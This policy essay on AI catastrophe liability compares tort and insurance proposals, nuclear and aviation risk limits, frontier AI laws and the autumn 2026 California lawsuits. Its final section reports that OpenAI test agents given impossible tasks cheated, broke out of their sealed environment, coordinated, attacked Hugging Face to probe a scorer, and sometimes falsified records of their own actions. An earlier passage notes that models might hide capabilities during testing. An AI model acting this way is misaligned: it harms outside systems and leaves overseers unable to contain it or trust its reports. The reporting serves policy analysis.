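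Coverage on that scale may not exist for AI. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed that month. The statement comes from the company's registration documents for selling shares. Companies use such documents to warn of everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the statement is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is good evidence that liability and private insurance could not cover one.

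### Proposals for AI

The most direct proposal, made by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to treat the development of the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil also wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the uninsurable risk while they still existed and had money. This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but a jury would have to estimate how close a minor accident had come to a disaster that has never happened.

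Whether courts would accept strict liability depends largely on two of the Restatement's factors, one of which is common usage. Only a few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of people use them. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as common usage because they run everywhere, even though few companies operate them. A court might treat AI the same way, or it might follow Posner and look at the particular activity, such as testing an unreleased model for hacking ability, which hardly anyone does.

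The other factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. A developer that says nobody yet knows how to make its models behave reliably can answer a charge of carelessness, but it has also given a good reason for strict liability. If it says that good practice would have prevented the accident, it has to explain why it didn't follow good practice. Whether reasonable care would have been enough may differ from one accident to another. Keeping a model inside a sealed test environment is a fairly ordinary engineering problem, much like inspecting tank cars, but making sure that it never tries to get out is harder.

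Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the nuclear liability system. Lawmakers would define "Critical AI Occurrences" as events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Only developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for them, and the law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap set well above those assets, and backed by matching insurance, would make more money available than unlimited liability does.

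Insurance can also counter overconfidence in a development race. Trout suggests that the developers who most underestimate the danger are likely to be the most successful, because optimism makes them invest more and move faster. An insurer with no stake in the race can charge such a company for a risk that its managers don't believe in. Insurers of AI would have few accident records to work from, so Trout expects them to study how accidents could happen, inspect their clients and pay for safety research. American nuclear insurers already pool their capacity and send specialist engineers into plants.

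The weak point is the size of the cap. Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would lead to more care, and thinks it would mainly reduce activity. In the example above, the $1 billion measure would cut the expected payout under a $200 billion cap by only $180 million a year, so no premium discount would justify it. Under a $2 trillion cap, it would cut the expected payout by $1.8 billion a year and be worth its cost. Trout's claim therefore assumes that few expensive precautions work, and nobody knows whether that is true. Insurers might also be unable to offer $2 trillion of coverage. Trout accepts that insurance cannot replace regulation and that governments would have to deal with strictly uninsurable risks.

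Under exclusive liability, however, a business that removed a model's safeguards and connected it to a power grid would owe nothing to the victims of any resulting accident. Trout defends this by arguing that developers are usually the least-cost avoiders, and more clearly so as models act more independently. This is plausible for a model that misbehaves on its own, but much less so for one that a careless customer has modified.

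Other scholars would keep the negligence standard and define what a reasonable AI developer does. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force because a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. They also want a federal body to certify developers, and a cap on liability to reward good safety practice. A standard that companies help to write can end up listing only their existing practices, but under The T.J. Hooper a court can require more.

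Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, raise a further problem of proof, because a developer may say that it neither intended nor foresaw what its agent did. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine the system for evidence of human choices. The goals it pursues would count as evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. Courts would then trace the causes and divide the blame among the developer, any company that modified the system, and its users. This would help to show who removed a safeguard and when, but a judge would still have to decide how many safeguards were enough.

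### The California lawsuits

In the autumn of 2026, three lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court tested how far existing law reaches. Two of them arose directly from OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All three use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets plaintiffs rely on a breach of almost any other law, but private plaintiffs can't win damages under it. Reports on the suits describe allegations and press statements, but no rulings yet.

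The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29, accusing it of breaking the state's computer crime statute, which forbids accessing a computer knowingly and without permission. LASST wants an injunction against further break-ins by OpenAI or its agents, and an OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

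LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This resembles strict liability but is much narrower, because it removes only one defense and the plaintiff still has to prove a legal wrong. Under the computer crime statute, LASST must prove knowledge, which is probably the hardest part of the case. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Switching off the safeguards against hacking for a test is some evidence for this allegation, but OpenAI can answer that it meant to keep the test sealed.

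LASST must also show an injury of its own, since Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public about the attack. If the court finds that this is not enough to count as an injury, it could dismiss the case before deciding whether OpenAI did wrong.

In the broadest suit, filed on November 12, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI seek to halt new models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including building superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Their only formal cause of action is under the Unfair Competition Law, but they also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's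 *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

The nonprofits allege that the developers have no reliable method of controlling their systems. This allegation closely resembles the Restatement's factor about risks that care cannot eliminate, and it explains why the nonprofits ask for a halt rather than better testing. But no statute plainly forbids building superintelligence, so they have to persuade a judge that general laws on nuisance and public health already forbid it.

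California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says the company admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability is part of the legal test for negligence.

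OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the large AI laboratories had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said it took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. The point about other laboratories is a weak legal defense for the reason Hand gave in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it could even help a future plaintiff show that reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

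None of the three suits makes a claim of strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. LASST relies on a computer crime, the four nonprofits on unfair competition, and the Attorney General on unfair competition and public nuisance. Public nuisance comes closest to strict liability, since Rylands grew out of the law of nuisance and a court can find a nuisance without finding that someone was careless.

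There are practical reasons for leaving the doctrine out. It mainly compensates for physical harm, whereas the July attack compromised servers and data. The plaintiffs also want court orders that change what developers do next, and none of them is a victim seeking to recover a loss. An order issued before the harm occurs is more useful than a right to damages when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for.

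## Risk limits and graded rules in nuclear power, aviation and biology

Regulators of nuclear power stations and airliners set limits, before any harm occurs, on how often the worst failures may happen. These limits turn the idea that greater hazards call for greater care into figures that engineers can check a design against.

### Core damage and health goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal that people living near a reactor should face a risk of dying in a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It has a similar goal for cancer. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual figures, which are a yearly risk of prompt death of at most 1 in 2 million for someone within a mile of the site, and a yearly risk of fatal cancer of at most 1 in 500,000 for someone within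 ten miles.

Nobody can observe risks that small, so the NRC uses two stand-ins, which NRC staff (1997) called subsidiary objectives. The *core damage frequency*, the yearly probability of an accident that damages the reactor's core, should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor. The yearly probability of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, should be no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met these objectives would average about one damaged core a century and one large early release every thousand years.

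Engineers calculate such figures by multiplication. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, the highest failure rate Canada allows for a safety system. This sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years. Analysts calculate the frequencies of many such sequences and add them up.

The historical meltdown rate is worse than the American objective. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Newer designs are probably safer, and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. But that tsunami disabled several safeguards at once, which shows that multiplying their separate failure probabilities can mislead.

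In China, South Korea and Hungary, new reactors have to meet a core damage figure ten times stricter than the one for existing reactors. This makes sense because it is much cheaper to add a safety system to a design than to a finished plant. The Dutch limit is 1 in a million for both old and new reactors, a hundred times stricter than the American objective. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure. Countries with similar reactors and expertise have therefore made very different choices about how much risk to accept.

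### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American airliners, sets stricter limits on more severe failures. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, about once in 1,000 flight hours. A major failure, which might injure people, may happen once in 100,000 hours, and a hazardous one, which might kill a few, once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, may happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Each of these steps in severity cuts the permitted frequency to a hundredth.

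The figure of one in a billion came from the accident record. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faulty aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the target was less than one. On the assumption that a large airplane can fail in about 100 ways that could each cause a fatal accident, each type of failure was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion flight hours.

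Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Over those 75 million hours, a failure that only just meets the limit has about a 7% chance of happening. If all 100 possible failures only just met it, the fleet would lose seven or eight airplanes.

A test lasting a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, so manufacturers rely on designs in which several parts would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. It also treats the numerical limits as a supplement to engineering judgment, since meeting them is some evidence that a design is safe but not always enough.

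Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had rated this kind of failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds, so the software never had to meet the strictest limit. Congress changed the law in 2020, and FAA guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

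### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even if they have already met the limit. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. In the passage quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal told the mine's owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice. One of the judges added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

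The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has no formula for deciding when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits. But its inspectors have rules of thumb, which go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A precaution can cost up to three times its benefits where workers are at risk. Where the public is at risk, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

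Suppose a precaution would prevent £1 million of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a company has to take it if it costs less than £1 million. Under the British rules of thumb, the company might have to spend up to £2 million if the risk to the public is low, and up to £10 million if it is high. A greater risk therefore raises the required spending in two ways, because the precaution prevents more harm and the company has to pay more for each pound of harm prevented.

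The British nuclear regulator combines this duty with two fixed levels of risk. A new plant should expose someone living off the site to a yearly risk of death no higher than 1 in 10,000. Once the risk is down to 1 in a million, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements. Between the two levels, the operator has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The system combines the absolute and proportional readings of the claim, because the operator's efforts do not excuse a new plant whose risk is above the upper level.

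### Graded rules and biosafety levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the broader principle a *graded approach*, which means making controls stricter where losing control is more likely or would have worse consequences. A small research reactor at a university, for instance, needs far less emergency planning than a power station.

Biologists grade laboratories in four levels. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe these levels in their manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below it.

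| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no food or drink, a door, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, which causes moderate disease | Restricted access, specific training, safety cabinets for procedures that may create splashes or aerosols |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, which can kill people who inhale them | Safety cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
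| 4 | Ebola virus, which is often fatal and spreads easily from samples | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, a shower on leaving, filtered exhaust air |

The manual describes equipment and conduct but sets no maximum probability of an escape, so a laboratory director knows what to build but not how safe it will be. This is sensible when accidents depend on needle pricks and human mistakes, whose probability is harder to calculate than that of pipe failures. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, which also link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

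A laboratory's biosafety level depends on the microbe and the planned work. A team that grows Ebola virus needs the same suits and filters whether or not it leads its field. The aviation and nuclear limits don't depend on how a company ranks against its competitors either. Safety engineering therefore supports the proportional and absolute readings, but offers no precedent for asking more of a company just because it is ahead.

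### F-N curves

A limit on one person's risk doesn't distinguish between a hundred accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators who care about the difference use an *F-N curve*, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, for each value of N. The regulator draws a line on the same graph, and a plant's curve has to stay below it.

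Both axes use a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, so the slope of the line shows how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. With a slope of minus 1, F is a constant divided by N. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants has a slope of minus 2, and Gordon and colleagues give it as

F = 0.001 / N²

It applies to accidents with more than about ten deaths. The table compares it with the line F = 0.0001 / N, which starts from the same point and has a slope of minus 1.

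| Deaths (N) | Slope of minus 1 | Dutch slope of minus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

With a slope of minus 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so F multiplied by N stays the same. The Dutch slope requires it to be a hundred times rarer, which adds the extra caution about large disasters that a simple expected-harm calculation leaves out. One objection is that the Dutch line could lead a government to spend more on preventing one accident with 1,000 deaths than on preventing 1,000 accidents with one death each. The usual answer is that a large accident also overwhelms hospitals and breaks up whole communities.

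The height of the line matters too. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested treating an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A line of slope minus 1 through that point would permit an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, which is 10,000 times as often as the Dutch limit permits. The levels for British nuclear sites are stricter. An accident with 100 deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and inspectors would prefer at most once in 10 million.

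All these limits apply to a single site or reactor, so they don't limit the total risk. A limit on each AI model wouldn't limit the total either. Gordon and colleagues say that adding up the risks from several reactors is an emerging problem in their field. An AI regulator would have to decide early whether a limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

### AI estimates on the same scale

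In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25%, having earlier given a range of 10% to 25%. The web page *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contrasts that range with Amodei's testimony to Congress, which compared AI models to cars and airplanes. It calls the comparison disingenuous. This is a little harsh, since Amodei was arguing for safety tests before release, which airplanes do have to pass. But the FAA would not certify an airplane if the head of the company that built it thought a catastrophe was anywhere near as likely as Amodei does.

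A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote of the risk of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. Amodei's 25% is harder to convert to a yearly extinction risk, because it has no end date and "very badly" might include outcomes short of extinction.

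If the F-N lines are extended on paper to eight billion deaths, the line with a slope of minus 1 would permit extinction once in 80 trillion years. The Dutch line would permit it with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. An extinction risk of 1% a year is 800 billion times the first limit and more than 10²⁰ times the second.

Limits on individual risk give a simpler comparison that doesn't require extrapolation. If each person has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe each year, that risk is 100 times the upper British level for people living near a nuclear site and 20,000 times the American goal for prompt deaths. Hubinger's estimate would have to be 100 times too high for the true risk to meet even the British upper level.

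These ratios don't measure the danger of AI. A nuclear analyst can take the failure rates of pumps and valves from operating records, but there are no such records for superintelligent systems, so nobody can calculate how often they escape control. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and other experts' judgments are far lower. It also covers everything that all developers might do over ten years, whereas the FAA's limit covers one kind of failure in one hour of flight. Spreading the 10% evenly over those years is artificial, since most of the danger would presumably come once systems were much more capable.

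Testing can't easily supply the missing failure rates. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that users have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. A capable model, unlike a brake, might also recognize a test and hide what it can do. AI developers also can't easily copy the aviation method of combining independent safeguards, because one AI model watching another may share its blind spots.

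The F-N lines are also poor guides at this scale. Regulators drew them for accidents that kill tens or thousands of people, and nobody could show that a risk is as low as 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger. The individual limits, by contrast, are too lax. The Dutch limit on one person's yearly risk is 1 in a million, so an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year would just meet it, although it would exceed the Dutch F-N limit by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Existing standards therefore provide no usable limit for a harm that could kill everyone, even if the probabilities were known. An estimated risk of 1% a year exceeds all the limits, but the limits themselves differ enormously.

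### Proposed thresholds for AI

There have been several attempts to fill the gap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies could choose their own thresholds, and most have chosen *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, without naming a maximum probability of harm.

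Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defended a version of this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They wanted companies to decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set capability thresholds, but to base most decisions on the capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They also thought regulators should ultimately define the acceptable risk. This is a reasonable compromise while the estimates are so poor, but a company can skip the first step and choose capability thresholds without saying what level of risk they correspond to.

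Siméon Campos and colleagues tried to link risk limits explicitly to graded safeguards in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They start with a tolerable level of risk, then match each measured level of capability with safeguards strong enough to keep risk below that limit. This is close to nuclear practice, where core damage frequency is a proxy for the health goals. But nuclear engineers can calculate roughly how often core damage leads to deaths, while AI developers have no comparable model for estimating deaths from a test score.

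Other proposals concern the probability itself. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate their chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, as physicists before the Trinity nuclear test had calculated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Scott Aaronson's 2% limit on the risk of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter", is one of the few numbers proposed, and would permit 160 million expected deaths. Häggström declines to name a number but thinks the limit should be far below the current risk.

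Lawmakers have so far defined the size of the harm more clearly than its probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's industrial criterion also uses 50 deaths but adds a frequency of once in 5,000 years. An F-N limit needs both numbers. SB 53 sets no frequency, so a company can argue at length about whether a risk is "material".

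### What history says about strict limits

Society has not always demanded the most care from the most dangerous technologies, so AI is not the only exception. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island and almost thirty years after the first American nuclear power station opened. Britain's criteria for major industrial accidents grew out of work that followed a 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough. The one-in-a-billion limit in aviation was a target for improving on a known accident rate.

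AI developers can therefore correctly say that early nuclear and aircraft companies also worked without numerical risk limits. But regulators in those industries could improve their rules after accidents that most of the population survived.

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. By that estimate coal is about 800 times as deadly, yet nobody requires a coal plant to show that its smoke has less than a 1 in a million chance of killing a given neighbor each year. Coal pollution kills people gradually and in many places, so those deaths don't appear on an F-N curve, which counts only accidents.

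Strict rules may partly explain nuclear power's low death rate, which would then be evidence that precautions work. But governments have clearly paid more attention to the possibility of a single disaster than to expected harm. If they had gone by expected harm, they would have been much stricter with coal. The example supports strict rules for AI only if the worst case deserves extra weight, as it does on the Dutch slope. It is also a reason not to neglect AI's smaller, more frequent harms.

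Sunstein warned that a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, and this happened in Germany. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the decision to close German reactors after Fukushima led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Whether precautions on AI cause similar harm depends on what people use instead. Germany had coal plants ready to run, while a hospital that waits a year for a better AI model can usually keep using the old one.

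Some rules also cost money without making anyone much safer. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) criticizes a target that limits the public's dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government says the target leads regulators to require expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The paper responds to Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which blamed regulation for part of the high cost of nuclear projects. The government also attributes some of the cost to retraining the industry after a gap of 22 years between starting up one power station and breaking ground for the next.

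Fingleton's taskforce wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with one that requires only proportionate measures. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* notes that a judge had already called the existing test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. The government has promised to define gross disproportion in legislation. According to an assessment reported by Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by late September. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the whole program rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks.

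The United States is moving in the same direction. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed to drop its rule that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable", which it said can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". It would adopt what it calls a graded approach, with stricter measures as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that, for lower doses, companies could use cost to show that more protection would be unreasonable. The NRC's example is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person). At the common estimate of one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem, that is about $10 million per death prevented.

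Both governments are relaxing the duty to keep reducing doses below the legal limits, though both say they will leave the limits unchanged. Doses may rise toward the limits once operators no longer have to reduce them. The NRC expects its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent this, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. But companies developed that practice while the old rule was in force, so the practice may not last without the rule.

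## What AI law requires of frontier developers and how they have behaved

Nuclear and aviation regulators limit how often a catastrophe may happen, but lawmakers have set no such limit for AI. They have instead required developers of the most capable models to assess their own risks, write down their precautions and report serious incidents. They identify these models mostly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

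### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on every company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). It adds heavier duties for models with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can argue that its model is less dangerous than this measure suggests, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it.

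Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations, almost four times the European threshold.

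The legal definition compares a model with the best of its time, so an old model could drop out of the class as the field advances, even though it could still do as much harm. The fixed number of operations partly prevents this.

Companies whose AI models pose systemic risks must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

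The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company defines tiers of risk in advance and decides before release whether a model's risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The limit is absolute in form, but each company proposes its own tiers, so how strict the limit is depends on the company and on how hard officials press it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign and has to show in some other way that it complies.

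Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order companies to withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European figure, so Llama 3.1 falls outside it. The full duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state every three months about catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It must also protect employees who report dangers.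 KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares these duties with those in New York and Illinois.

California's law doesn't set a standard for managing catastrophic risks. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage them, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable.

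The revenue threshold spares start-ups from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded company that sold nothing until it had built superintelligence would have only the lighter duties, however dangerous its research models were.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still calls for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is almost exactly the proportional reading, but the enforceable duties mostly concern disclosure.

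| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
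| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 and will require yearly audits by outsiders from 2028.

The American fines are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a developer could easily gain more than that by skipping a month of tests. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, and false statements about safety can lead to lawsuits under other laws.

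### Computing power as a measure of hazard

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with the same threshold.

Newsom's objection was a good one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. A month later, DeepSeek built a reasoning model on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests.

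Training methods also keep improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training.

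These laws also leave a gap for specialized models, since they cover only models with general abilities. Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and even a much larger version might fall outside them. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, though no frontier AI law required this precaution.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure, and models trained with more of it can do more on average. Regulators can use the filter to decide which models to examine, then use tests to decide what precautions those models need.

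This is reasonable as long as the threshold is low enough. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer wastes some money on tests, but if a dangerous model stays below it, the law may not require anyone to test that model. That favors the European threshold, together with the Commission's power to add smaller models. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the state's definitions each year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues to carrying out laws like SB 53, still treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices for the state.

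### The attack on Hugging Face

These laws are meant to cover companies like OpenAI, but the threshold had little to do with what went wrong there in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models, without the safeguards it puts on public models, could exploit software flaws. The agents should have had no contact with one another or with outside systems.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

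Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

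OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later (Fortune, 2026). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment.

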